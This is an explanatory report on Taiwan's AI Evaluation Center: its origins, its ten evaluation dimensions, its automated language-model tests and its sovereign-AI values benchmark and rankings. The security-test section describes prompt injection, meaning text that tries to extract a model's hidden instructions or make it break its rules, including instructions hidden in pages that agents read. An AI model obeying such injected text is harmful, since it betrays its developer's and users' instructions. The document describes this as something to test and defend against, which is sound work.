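# Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center and how it tests AI models

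## What the Center is and why Taiwan set it up

The AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) is a Taiwanese government body that tests artificial intelligence products, mainly language models. Its full name is the AI Product and System Evaluation Center. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) launched it in December 2023, and the ministry's Administration for Digital Industries oversees it. The Center sets criteria for judging AI products and tests models against some of them. MODA hopes the tests will eventually lead to certificates that buyers in Taiwan and abroad accept.

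A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow others, and then train it further to answer questions. Its answers about a country therefore depend on what people have written about that country, and in which language. To compare models, testers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Teaching slides from National Taiwan University (2024) show the basic design, in which the tester gives two models the same inputs and checks their outputs against the same standard answers. The slide also includes the question of what the tester should ask, which no scoring rule settles.

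Taiwanese people write Chinese in Traditional characters, while people in mainland China use Simplified ones. Software can easily convert Simplified text to Traditional, but the converted text keeps the mainland's vocabulary and assumptions. A model trained mostly on mainland text may therefore answer a Taiwanese user's question about "our" constitution by describing the constitution of the People's Republic of China.

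Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council estimated in December 2024 that Simplified Chinese makes up at most 2% of the training data of OpenAI's models, and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. This outside estimate appears in *調查報告*, an investigation report issued in April 2025 by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog.

### The model that Academia Sinica withdrew

The watchdog began its inquiry because of an embarrassment in October 2023. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, had put a trial version of a model called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. One of its laboratories had built the model by adapting Meta's Llama 2 to Traditional Chinese. The academy released it on Friday 6 October, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, whose report, *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023), played up the story. The academy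 took the model down within days.

The model gave wrong answers to a handful of simple questions. When a user asked for the date of National Day, it gave the mainland's, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. Users also reported that it gave the mainland's anthem as the national anthem and drew on the mainland's constitution (Ting and Chung, 2023, *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*). The Liberty Times reported that it named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader in other answers.

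Academia Sinica replied that the model was the partial result of individual researchers' work and not an official product. The researcher in charge said that nobody had designed it for such questions, and that generative models are prone to "hallucinations", meaning fluent but false output. Other scholars blamed different parts of the training data. Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at the academy, pointed to Chinese web content that had come in with Llama 2. Liu Yu-cheng, a sociologist interviewed in *AI的價值觀* (陳, 2023), said that the developers had taken mainland datasets and merely converted the characters.

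The training data is a more likely cause than hallucination, which can explain a wrong date but not why the errors users reported all pointed to the same country. It is harder to tell whether the fault lay in Meta's original model or in the material the laboratory added. Retraining the model without that material would have helped to show which.

The Control Yuan took the case as a sign of a wider failure and faulted both MODA and the cabinet. It was concerned about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that runs under a country's own laws and reflects its language, knowledge and outlook. Its main example was TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, a Traditional Chinese model that the science council had begun in April 2023. TAIDE's team had collected 58 datasets from public bodies by approaching them one at a time. The government's open data platform held only two of these in full, a Finance Ministry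 dictionary and a list of tourist sights in Tainan. Of 186 government websites, four had waived copyright so that developers could copy the text freely, and three of those belonged to MODA and its agencies.

One episode shows how little the ministries talked to each other. MODA said it had passed about 1,692 datasets to the TAIDE team after a meeting in August 2023, but it did not know that the team had used none of them.

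MODA answered that the platform is meant to list whatever agencies release, for any user, and not to collect or clean data for one particular need. It promised clearer copyright labels on government sites. Its deputy minister, Lin Yi-ching, described a draft law that would make data easier to release and protect the officials who release it, but conceded that the draft contained no penalties. The watchdog doubted that the labels would help much and noted that without penalties, the law could do little to make agencies release data.

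The inquiry's remit included evaluation, but its four findings cover only training data, copyright, the uptake of TAIDE, and computing power and electricity. It thus left open whether better testing would have caught the model's errors before the public did. The case is now closed. The entry for 14 April 2026 in the Control Yuan's list of completed investigations, *監察院交通及採購委員會調查報告結案情形一覽表*, credits the inquiry with helping to create a national training corpus of more than 1.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The draft data law was still before the cabinet.

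### Founding and organisation

MODA announced plans for the Center weeks before the withdrawn model appeared, so it did not found the Center in response to the model. In September 2023, the Taipei Times reported a deputy minister's announcement that MODA would set up an evaluation center by the end of that year or early the next.

The mandate came from the Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0, the cabinet's programme for 2023 to 2026. One of its tasks is to establish an evaluation center for AI products and systems and to promote AI standards that connect with international ones. It is unclear when the cabinet approved the plan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a later plan for spreading AI through industry, gives February 2023 in one place and April 2024 in another. February 2023 fits better, since the ministry's officials were already quoting the plan in March 2024.

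The Center launched on 6 December 2023 at Taipei Tech, a university in the capital. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, and Cheng-Chung Wu, who chaired the science council, attended. Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023) also lists representatives from Meta, Microsoft, the developers of TAIDE and several industry associations, but not from Google or OpenAI.

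Two officials at the Administration for Digital Industries, 林 and 鍾 (2024), date the Center's founding to December 2023 in *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI評測合作議題及參與「Big Data and AI World 2024」研討會參訪交流報告*, their report on a visit to British standards bodies. Some accounts give 2024, the year of the Center's first major document. That document, the agency's *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), released in March, is a draft guideline for evaluating AI products and systems.

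The 2024 draft guideline defines the Center as just two committees, which also look after a website. A steering committee sets policy and promotes the evaluation system, and a technical review group checks that the test items are sound and complete. Two outside institutes, which the guideline lists as executing bodies, do the practical work: the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a large applied research organisation, and the National Institute of Cyber Security. Three ITRI managers also travelled to London with the two officials in March 2024 to discuss testing methods. The cyber security institute contributes its experience in security testing.

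Tang described a planned structure with two tiers. In the upper tier, the Center would decide what to evaluate, and a development laboratory would build the tools for it. In the lower tier, testing laboratories would use those tools to test products and write reports. MODA would run the first testing laboratory as a pilot, and private ones would follow from 2025.

Neither the launch announcement nor the guideline gives a budget or headcount for the Center. The entire budget of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) was NT$13.6 billion in 2023, NT$14.9 billion in 2024 and NT$10.5 billion in 2025, according to its annual performance report, *114年度施政績效報告*. Evaluation is one of four strands in the ministry's AI work, alongside training people, developing technology and spreading AI through industry. MODA wants the tests to make AI safer and to help Taiwanese firms sell abroad.

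### What the Center can and cannot require

The launch announcement referred to rules that AI products in Taiwan "should adhere to", but the guideline that followed three months later is voluntary. It covers five industries that MODA supervises: information, telecommunications, broadcasting, cyber security and internet services. Even for language-model products in its "high" risk tier, the guideline only recommends testing. Developers may decide whether to test language-model products in the two tiers below.

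Neither document gives the Center the power to demand access to a model or block its release. Taiwan also had no general AI law from which the Center could derive such a power. The AI Basic Act was still a draft, which the science council put out for public comment between July and September 2024.

Whether the Center needs a developer's permission to test a model depends on how the developer distributes it. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, so anyone may download and run the model, and the Center can test it without asking. Other companies keep the weights and sell access through an API, a connection that lets outside software send text to the model and receive its output. Once such a model is on sale, the Center can test it like any other customer. Before release, the Center can test it only if the company chooses to give it access.

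### The April 2024 meeting with foreign developers

MODA sought that goodwill on 17 April 2024, when Tang met representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first half of the meeting covered deceptive AI content on online platforms, where MODA did have some authority because it had become the regulator of large online advertising platforms that same week. In the second half, MODA invited the companies to submit models to the Center. A full transcript, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records each company's answer.

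Tang gave the example of asking a model to translate an English sentence about potatoes into Taiwanese Mandarin. The output should use 馬鈴薯, the Taiwanese word for potato, rather than 土豆, the mainland one. Companies would see only a sample of the test questions, which is sensible because a developer who has them all can train a model on them. In return for access, each company would get reports showing whether a new version had improved or got worse.

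Meta had the least to lose, because it already published the weights of its Llama models. Its representative, Max Chen, said he would be interested in the results. He also offered to take the Center's standards to the team behind Meta's chatbot, which had no early plans to launch in Taiwan. But he objected to holding a general-purpose model for a worldwide audience to a local standard of language. Tang agreed that the accuracy test should apply to models that someone has adapted for Taiwan, not to the foundation models they are built on. This was a real concession, because many people in Taiwan use global products that nobody has adapted in this way, and those products are the most likely to reproduce the imbalance in the training data in their answers.

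OpenAI's representative, Teddy Lee, said the company already had a programme that gave outside researchers access to its models. He imagined something similar for the Center, possibly with extra access, once he had spoken to the colleagues who ran the programme. Microsoft's representative said that the company only licensed its language model and probably could not comment.

Google was the most reluctant. Anita Chen, speaking for the company, warned that submitting a model could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets, and noted that the EU's AI Act did not require it. Google preferred to publish documentation on a model's intended uses and known risks. Part of its reluctance came from a misunderstanding. In its written question, MODA had asked companies to "submit the model", but Tang wanted only API access shortly before release, like the access companies give to red teams (testers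 who look for ways to make a model misbehave). Chen said she would take the clarified request back to her team. Tang asked for an answer within 14 days, while participants could still add to the transcript, but the transcript contains no commitment from Google.

Tang also told Meta that testing would not necessarily "gate" a release. It was meant to warn a company early if its chatbot fell short of local expectations, and the company would decide how to respond.

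The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) described the meeting more favorably than the transcript does. It wrote that all the companies had a positive attitude to evaluation and that Meta and OpenAI had agreed in a preliminary way. The claim about Meta and OpenAI is fair if "preliminary" is taken literally. The claim that all the companies were positive is generous to Google and hard to reconcile with Microsoft's answer.

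There is little evidence of what followed. Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南*, a secondary guide whose dating is unreliable, reports that the Center has tested 42 models. That figure does not show how the Center got access to them. It could have tested any model already on sale through the public API, without the early access that Tang had asked for.

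## The ten evaluation dimensions and the tests behind them

In a March 2024 draft guideline, the Administration for Digital Industries set out ten dimensions on which testers can judge an AI product. The guideline also sorts products into four risk tiers and describes the Center's first automated tests.

It is unclear whether the draft was finalized. It allows MODA, the Administration or the Center to amend it by announcement, and MODA's approach to risk has since changed. In July 2026 the ministry issued an AI risk classification framework for other ministries. The framework has 20 kinds of risk and a single judgement of "high-risk or not", whereas the draft has four tiers. The Meishi Journal guide, updated in March 2026, still describes ten dimensions and four tiers, along with some newer tests. It is a weak source because it dates GPT-5 test results to 2024, the year before OpenAI released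 the model.

### What the ten dimensions mean

The table paraphrases the draft's definitions and shows which dimensions the first automated tool covered.

| Dimension | Meaning in the 2024 draft guideline | First automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The developer has assessed what happens if part of the product fails and has prepared a response, so that it does not harm people, property or the environment | None |
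| Explainability | People can trace or describe how the model's inputs lead to its outputs, and so give reasons for its decisions | None |
| Resilience | The product adapts to different environments, needs and conditions | None |
| Fairness | The product treats groups and individuals equally, without bias or discrimination | Swapping personal attributes |
| Accuracy | The product's outputs come close to the true result | Taiwanese vocabulary |
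| Transparency | Users know enough about the product's purpose, training data and design to avoid relying on false assumptions | None |
| Accountability | The developer answers for what the product does and can trace its decisions | None |
| Reliability | The model performs steadily despite interference, noise or unusual input | Keywords and misspellings |
| Privacy | The developer grades and controls the risk that the product exposes facts about a person, such as health or credit | Text in the format of personal numbers |
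| Security | The product protects its functions and data from attack, unauthorised access and misuse | Prompt injection |

Safety, resilience and reliability are easy to confuse, but a self-driving delivery van could do well on one and badly on the others. The van is safe if it stops without hitting anyone when its camera fails, resilient if a company that has used it in Taipei can move it to mountain roads, and reliable if it still recognises a stop sign in heavy rain.

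Officials have not always used these terms as the draft defines them. Tang once listed "resilience against attacks" among the qualities the Center tests, but the draft puts resistance to attack under security. The Chinese term for resilience, 彈性, ordinarily means flexibility, which may explain why the draft's definition is about adapting.

Transparency, explainability and accountability also overlap. When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, transparency concerns what the bank has disclosed about the software in general. Explainability concerns the reasons for this refusal, and accountability concerns who must answer for it if it was wrong. According to the draft, a transparent product is not necessarily fair or safe.

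### Where the list came from

Tang told foreign developers in April 2024 that the Center "basically took a union" of several foreign sources. The main one is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The others are the EU's AI Act, standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and parts of ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

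The draft guideline lists only four references: the NIST framework, the EU Act, and two Taiwanese schemes, one for testing the security of mobile apps and one for labelling secure internet-connected devices. The inclusion of the Taiwanese schemes suggests that the Administration was already thinking about how to certify products as well as how to measure them. The introduction mentions ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, but the guideline never mentions ATLAS. If ATLAS influenced the guideline, it most likely did so in the security test.

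Some of the definitions differ from NIST's. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected harmful events or changes, and pairs resilience with security. The Taiwanese definition of resilience is more about adjusting and extending a product than withstanding such events. The draft's "reliability" is closer to NIST's "robustness", which means steady performance under varied circumstances. NIST uses "reliability" to mean performing as required, without failure, over a given time. A company that has tested its product against NIST's terms therefore cannot assume it has covered the Taiwanese terms of the same name.

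NIST's framework includes accuracy under "valid and reliable" but doesn't give it a separate heading. According to the transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told Meta's representative that accuracy was the only criterion absent from the framework, and called it "somewhat domestic". The test for accuracy is domestic, but the draft's definition isn't specific to Taiwan. The definition also discusses two standard faults in training. An underfitted model does badly even on the data it learned from, while an overfitted one does well on that data and badly on anything new.

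### The four risk tiers

Developers use the dimensions to decide what to examine and the risk tier to decide whether to have the product tested. The draft describes risk as roughly the impact of an event multiplied by its likelihood, but developers find the tier by looking up the product's use in a list that the Administration for Digital Industries adapted from the draft EU AI Act.

- **Unacceptable risk** covers systems that manipulate people in ways that cause physical or mental harm, score citizens on their behaviour, or identify people en masse for law enforcement. The draft declares these prohibited, though a voluntary guideline cannot itself ban anything.
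- **High risk** covers critical infrastructure, remote biometric identification, school admissions and grading, recruitment, credit scoring and welfare benefits, law enforcement, border control, and the courts and democratic processes. Developers may have such products evaluated according to their field of use.
- **Limited risk** covers chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and systems that generate deepfakes. The company decides whether to test, but should warn people before they use the system about the harm that interacting with it could do.
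- **Low risk** covers video games, spam filters and everything else. Companies manage these products themselves.

The warning for limited-risk products differs from the EU approach, which mainly requires telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The list is also out of date, because the final EU Act, adopted later in 2024, moved emotion recognition into its high-risk category and banned most uses of it in workplaces and schools.

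The draft's risk tiers fit language models badly. It recommends automated tests only for language models in the high-risk tier, but it lists chatbots, the most familiar language-model products, as limited risk. Read literally, it does not recommend testing the general-purpose assistants whose makers Tang was trying to win over a month later.

The two rules can reasonably be reconciled because the tiers classify uses rather than models. A language model is limited-risk when it chats with shoppers and high-risk when an employer uses it to sort job applications. This works for products with a single purpose. A general assistant can do either job, though, and its developer may never learn which one a customer has chosen. The draft warns that developers may overlook risks that arise only in a particular setting, but it has no rule for a product whose uses fall into several tiers.

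The draft also leaves unclear who should arrange the test. It defines a developer as anyone who develops, designs or maintains an AI product, and adds that a client who commissions one may count as the developer. An employer who subscribes to a ready-made assistant and pastes in job applications does not clearly fit either description. The draft's advice that organisations test AI products obtained from others would cover this employer, but only as general good practice.

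The Meishi Journal guide describes full evaluation as "mandatory" for high-risk products, which the voluntary draft does not support.

### How the first automated tests worked

The first tool tested only language models, for accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness. A tester selects a dimension, a risk tier and a field of use on a web page. The tool then sends questions to the product through its API, checks the replies and displays the results. The draft's sample code uses OpenAI's API to translate an English sentence into Traditional Chinese.

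Developers must also supply the product's settings, so that the Center tests the same configuration that customers get. One setting, "temperature", controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At most temperatures, a model can give different answers to the same question. Other settings limit the length of an answer or discourage repetition.

The draft guideline does not specify the number of questions, the pass mark, how many times to repeat each question, or how the chosen risk tier changes the test. Another laboratory could build a similar test from this description but could not reproduce the Center's scores.

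#### Accuracy

For the accuracy test, the Center compiles a bank of distinctively Taiwanese words: concrete and abstract nouns, verbs, adjectives and terms from particular fields. The tool then checks whether the model uses them. Tang's example of the two words for potato falls under this test.

This measures something that matters in a product for Taiwanese users, and a computer can mark it easily. But it is a very narrow measure of accuracy. A model that got every fact right could fail for using mainland vocabulary, while one that chose every word correctly could pass and still give 1 October as Taiwan's National Day, an error also made by the model that Academia Sinica withdrew.

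The Center seems to have broadened its approach since then. The Meishi Journal guide describes accuracy tests of factual correctness, legal understanding and reasoning that draw on high-school exam questions. 邱 (2026) reports in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* that MODA now uses such questions, although the ministry presents them as tests of language and social understanding rather than accuracy.

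#### Reliability

Reliability has three tasks. In one, the tester produces a short passage containing several words from the Taiwanese word bank and asks the model to extract the keywords. The model passes if its keywords match the original words. In another, the model writes a passage around a single word and must then pick out that word, which tests whether its writing and summarising are consistent.

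The remaining task uses misspellings. The tester puts a word into a short sentence, replaces one of the word's characters with a wrong one or scrambles their order, and asks the model to translate the sentence. In an invented example, the tester writes 馬玲薯 instead of 馬鈴薯 ("potato"), replacing the middle character with one that sounds the same. A model that still translates the word as "potato" has handled the error.

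Only the misspelling task fits the draft's definition, which concerns performance under noise and interference. The other tasks test whether a model can summarise clean text. The stated purpose of the misspelling task is to find out whether the product can identify wrong characters, but a model can pass by correcting the mistake without pointing it out.

#### Security

The security test covers prompt injection, in which someone writes text designed to make a model disregard its developer's instructions. The tool sends the model some text meant to make it reveal its hidden instructions and other text meant to make it break its rules, then checks whether either attempt worked.

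Prompt injection is a serious weakness of language models, so it was a sensible place to start. But a model that passes has only resisted the attacks in the collection and may still be vulnerable to others. The draft also describes only text that the tester submits directly, whereas attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that a product reads while it works. This matters more now that many products act as agents. Checking the rest of the definition, such as whether stored data is protected from unauthorised access, requires ordinary security testing of the whole product.

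#### Privacy

The tester submits short prompts, and the tool checks the model's replies for text in the format of a national identity, landline, mobile or credit card number. Humans help with the check where necessary.

A number's format does not show whether it belongs to anyone. If a user asks for a sample identity number to test a web form and the model invents one, the tool could count this as a leak. A model that reveals a named person's illness in plain prose would pass, although the draft's definition of private information includes physical health. The human check could catch some of these errors, but the draft has no guidance on distinguishing real numbers from invented ones.

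A better test would try to recover information that the tester knows to be real and private. The newer tests described in the Meishi Journal guide include something similar, attacks that try to extract personal information from a model.

#### Fairness

The fairness test changes one personal attribute in a question and checks whether the answer stays the same. The Administration for Digital Industries lists 16 attributes: race, skin colour, age, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, nationality, place of residence, religion, politics, occupation, marriage, pregnancy, breastfeeding, physical or mental disability, and family care duties.

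In an example with invented numbers, a tester writes 100 job applications and asks a model to accept or reject each applicant for an interview. The tester submits each application twice, changing only whether the applicant is pregnant. The model accepts both versions in 60 pairs and rejects both in 28. It accepts only the applicant who is not pregnant in 10 pairs, and only the pregnant applicant in 2. In total, it accepts 70 applicants who are not pregnant and 62 who are.

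The model's answers agree in 88 of the 100 pairs, so a simple consistency score would be 88%. The score would be the same if the 12 mismatches had split six each way, which a high temperature setting could easily cause. A split of 10 to 2 is harder to explain by chance. If each mismatch were equally likely to go either way, at least 10 of the 12 would go against the pregnant applicants only about 2% of the time (79 chances in 4,096).

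The tester therefore needs to know the direction of the mismatches as well as their number. Submitting some applications twice, unchanged, would also help show how often the model contradicts itself. The draft mentions only whether the answers are consistent.

Consistency is also the wrong goal for some questions. A pregnant woman who asks whether she can take a medicine should often get a different answer from a woman who is not pregnant. The test suits decisions where the attribute should make no difference, such as most hiring decisions, so whoever writes the test has to choose its questions carefully.

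This test may have had another version. 林 and 鍾 report that on their visit to London in March 2024, the delegation told the Alan Turing Institute that Taiwan used local vocabulary and cultural references to test both fairness and accuracy. The draft from the same month includes the vocabulary bank in the tests for accuracy and reliability, but not in those for fairness.

### Dimensions without an automated test

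Safety, explainability, resilience, transparency and accountability had no automated test in the first tool. Tang nevertheless described the Center as testing all ten dimensions, which could be true only if people judged these five. At the April 2024 meeting, Tang said some items needed expert review or input from society. To gather that input, MODA was holding "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public discuss what they want from AI. The draft does not explain how a reviewer should score a product or how an assembly's views would become a test.

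What it offers is a long list of management advice, some of which bears on these dimensions. It advises companies to:

- name the staff who monitor a system and handle incidents;
- offer a remedy to people whom the system harms;
- ask users whether they can understand its outputs;
- tell business customers about its remaining risks and known limits;
- keep backup systems, and withdraw products whose risks they cannot control.

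An auditor could check much of this from a company's records. The records would be useful evidence of accountability, which depends largely on how people organise their work. They would be weaker evidence of explainability, because a company can have a procedure for explaining its model's decisions even if nobody can actually explain them.

The Center's later public comparisons do not cover the five dimensions that lack a test. Taiwan News reported that the Center had assessed 163 language models on their grasp of Traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values.

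### Plans for images, sound and video

In April 2024, Tang planned to start by testing language models and models that classify images, then add models that detect objects in images in 2025, and later audio, generated video and multimodal models (which handle several kinds of material at once). Timmy Lin, speaking for the Center, said that tests for object detection, audio classification, image generation and multimodal models were in development.

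Some of this work may have reached the testing stage. According to the Meishi Journal guide, the Center judges vision models on how often they recognise an object, how precisely they locate it, and how well they work in poor light or when the object is partly hidden. For medical AI, the guide describes measuring sensitivity (the share of sick patients a system detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) against Taiwanese clinical data. It lists voice, video and AI agents as future work.

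The ten dimensions can apply to all these products, but most of the 2024 tests cannot. An object detector, for example, has no vocabulary to check. A fairness test for it would need photographs of different people in comparable scenes, which are much harder to produce than two versions of a sentence.

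## Testing for Taiwanese language, society and values

The vocabulary test in the 2024 draft checks a model's word choice but not its knowledge of Taiwan. In March 2025 the Center began a broader benchmark with three parts: Chinese literacy, civic literacy and "Taiwan values". MODA presents the benchmark as a test of sovereign AI.

### What Lin means by sovereign AI

Lin Yi-ching, who answered the Control Yuan's inquiry as deputy minister and is now the digital minister, defines sovereign AI by where the servers are and whose outlook the model reflects. 吳 (2026) reports in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* that anyone who runs a model on servers in a country must obey that country's law, and that a model usually has the viewpoint and ideology of the country that trained it.

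A model can meet one of these conditions without the other, and the Center's benchmark covers only the model's answers. If a Taiwanese bank downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Taipei, its customers' data stays under Taiwanese law, but the model's answers may reflect the Chinese government's positions. If the bank rents an American model, it may be happy with the answers while its data goes to servers abroad.

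Others in Taiwan use the term more for industrial capacity. 戴豪君, an associate professor at Shih Hsin University, argues in Newtalk's *AI 主權非「全都自己來」* (2026) that no country has to build everything itself, from chips to models, and that Taiwan should start by identifying its strengths and weaknesses. On that view, a model's opinions are a fairly small part of AI sovereignty.

### How the three tests work

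For the two literacy tests, the Center uses questions from the last five years of the General Scholastic Ability Test, Taiwan's university entrance exam. It takes the language questions from the Chinese paper and the society questions from the social studies paper. This is a sensible shortcut because professional examiners wrote the questions, the answers are settled, and nobody can accuse the Center of inventing them to suit a particular company.

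The exams were meant for teenagers, though, and don't quite measure what the Center wants to know. The Chinese paper includes classical literature, which Taiwan shares with the mainland, so a model that learned mostly from mainland text could do well on it. The social studies paper covers history, geography and civics, so a good score on it shows general school knowledge, some of which has little to do with Taiwan.

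The values test is not based on an exam. Lin says its questions concern matters on which Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree with each other but not with China. As an example, he says the media in Taiwan are a "fourth estate" that keeps watch on the government, while in China they are its mouthpiece.

That is a topic more than a question, and the wording would matter a great deal. "What role do the media play in Taiwan?" has a factual answer, and a well-informed model could give it even if its developers had trained it to defend censorship. Such questions measure knowledge of Taiwan. Agreement with Taiwanese values can be measured only by questions that call for an opinion, such as "What role should the media play?"

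MODA's release of 2 September 2026, which 邱 reproduces, leaves out how many questions there are, who wrote and approved the values questions, and what formula turns three scores into one rank. The 2024 draft guideline gives the Center's technical review group the job of checking test items, so that group would be the natural body to approve the questions. But the guideline is a year older than the benchmark and doesn't cover values.

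### Results from the first round to November 2026

The Meishi Journal guide describes a first published round of tests on 42 models. The round included GPT-5, so it must have taken place between that model's release in August 2025 and the guide's last update in March 2026. The guide incorrectly dates it to 2024.

Among smaller models, those with fewer than 13 billion parameters (weights), Taiwan's TAIDE did better than Google's Gemma in Traditional Chinese. GPT-5 led the large models in reasoning across subjects. Another American model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, came first on Taiwan values. Some Chinese models also did reasonably well on values, which the guide attributes to distillation (training one model on another's output) rather than real understanding. It gives no evidence for this, and nobody could tell from a test score which explanation is right.

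The next ranking came out on 6 May 2026. APMIC, a Taiwanese company, announced that its ACE-1 model ranked in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values, according to Wang in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*. This is the company's own account. mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* reports that a version of ACE-1 had also passed the Center's separate trustworthiness test.

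By 29 July, the Center had tested 163 models (CNA's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026)). By the September release, it had tested 188 models from the United States, Europe, China and Taiwan. The top three were all American: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. A model from the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth, and models from APMIC and Hon Hai's research institute made the top 20.

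Gemini-2.5-Pro is a surprising entry on that list because Google had launched newer models by then. It is unclear from the release whether the Center had not tested them or they did worse than Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Lin was most pleased with Yating, whose model has 30 billion parameters. He said the three models ahead of it had more than a trillion each. American developers rarely publish such figures, so his number is probably an estimate, but the gap is surely large. A smaller model needs less electricity and can run without a big data centre, so it is easier to keep in Taiwan, which is the half of Lin's definition that the benchmark doesn't cover.

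Hon Hai, the electronics manufacturer also known as Foxconn, announced the latest result on 27 November. Its 31-billion-parameter model, FoxBrain v2.1, ranked second overall. It scored 96.20% on Chinese literacy, 91.37% on civic literacy and 98.00% on Taiwan values, according to SETN's *鴻海研究院FoxBrain 台灣主權AI評測居全球第2*, which carries a news agency story about the company's press release. Hon Hai said that FoxBrain had beaten mainstream frontier models that have 10 to 100 times as many parameters. It also cautioned that the scores reflect this set of questions under these conditions and don't measure the model's language, reasoning or industrial use in general.

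The Center issued a table of the top 20 models in September, but MODA's written release gives no scores for American or Chinese models and no rankings for Chinese ones. Without those scores, a reader of Hon Hai's announcement cannot tell by how much FoxBrain beat the third-placed model.

The September ranking does not fit well with Lin's theory that a model takes on the outlook of the country that trained it. If that were the only influence, American models should have done badly on a test of Taiwanese outlook. They may have compensated with high scores on the exam questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's first place on values in the earlier round suggests otherwise. A more likely explanation is that MODA chose points on which Taiwan and China disagree, and most Americans side with Taiwan on press freedom or elections. The test is therefore better at measuring how much a model's views differ from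 Beijing's than how Taiwanese they are. A question on compulsory national health insurance, which Taiwan has and Americans argue about, would better distinguish a Taiwanese outlook from an American one.

### Leaked questions and scores near 100%

Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions in its training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. The risk is high for the two literacy tests because past exam papers are public. The open dataset *taiwan exams* already offers Taiwanese exam questions and their answer options in machine-readable form. It includes biology questions, which doesn't prove that the Chinese and social studies papers circulate in the same form, but anyone could convert those too. Contamination can happen even if a developer doesn't intend to cheat, because a program that gathers text from the web will also collect exam papers.

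The Center could check for this with fairly little work by reporting scores for each exam year. If a model does much better on papers from before its training ended than on the newest one, it has probably memorised some answers. The Center could also reorder the options. National Taiwan University's 2024 slides describe an experiment in which researchers moved every correct answer to option A, which raises the score of a model that tends to guess A. The slides also note that a model may reply with a sentence when the marking program is set up to read a letter, so part of a score can depend on how the tester interprets the replies.

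The Meishi Journal guide says that developers who submit a product can practise on about 1,725 public questions before a formal test with confidential ones. If the guide is right, this is a good design. It isn't clear whether the ranking of 188 models also uses confidential questions. The exam questions can't be confidential, because the exam papers are already public.

MODA also supplies training text to at least one company that its Center ranks. The ministry's corpus of Taiwanese material grew from 0.6 billion to 6.5 billion tokens in its first year, and APMIC trains models on it, according to yam News' *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). There is no sign that the corpus contains test questions. More than half of it, about 3.5 billion tokens, came from the environment ministry and covers subjects such as water quality and climate. Still, because MODA both helps to train models and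 ranks them, it should publish what it has done to keep those roles separate.

Even without contamination, scores as high as FoxBrain's leave little room to rank models. If every question counts equally and the Center asked each one once, Hon Hai's percentages show the minimum length of each test. A score of 98.00% requires at least 50 questions (one wrong), 96.20% at least 79 (three wrong), and 91.37% at least 139 (12 wrong). The tests may be longer, because larger numbers of questions can give the same percentages.

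Suppose that the values test has 100 questions, so that FoxBrain got two wrong. Those 100 are a sample of all the questions the Center might have asked on the same subjects, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual margin of error for a share *p* of *n* questions is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 98% of 100 questions, that comes to 2.7 percentage points, or a range from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%. The formula breaks down this close to the ceiling. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, copes better:

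| Number of questions | Wrong answers at 98% | 95% range for the model's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 500 | 10 | 96.4% to 98.9% |

Suppose a rival scores 95% on the same 100 questions, and the two models' results differ on only three of them, all in FoxBrain's favour. If the models were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model one time in four, so this would be poor evidence that FoxBrain is better. Positions near the top of the values ranking probably mean very little. Civic literacy, where FoxBrain still got more than 8% wrong, leaves more room to distinguish the leading models.

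A longer test would narrow the range, but it would not show how a model behaves in conversation. The Center reports the share of correct answers, which suggests that the model picks from set options or that a marker compares its reply with a set answer. A model that chose "the media oversee the government" in a test could still repeat the official account of the arrests when a user asks it to summarize a news story about arrested journalists. The errors that embarrassed Academia Sinica in 2023 came from users' ordinary questions, so a test with open-ended answers would better reflect how those errors arose. It would also take longer to mark, and markers would disagree more.

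### Should a ministry test for values?

The test is meant as a safeguard. Lin says a model can answer in flawless Traditional characters while applying another country's political narrative, legal system or social context. Many users would not notice. The Control Yuan's 2025 report goes further, tying sovereign AI to the survival of the nation's culture and values. In Newtalk's *國會助理憂價值判斷外包AI 學者提醒留意中國內容* (2026), Ho Cheng-hui, deputy secretary-general of the security association 台灣安保協會, similarly warned legislators' offices that poor data or Chinese content could distort what their AI tools produce.

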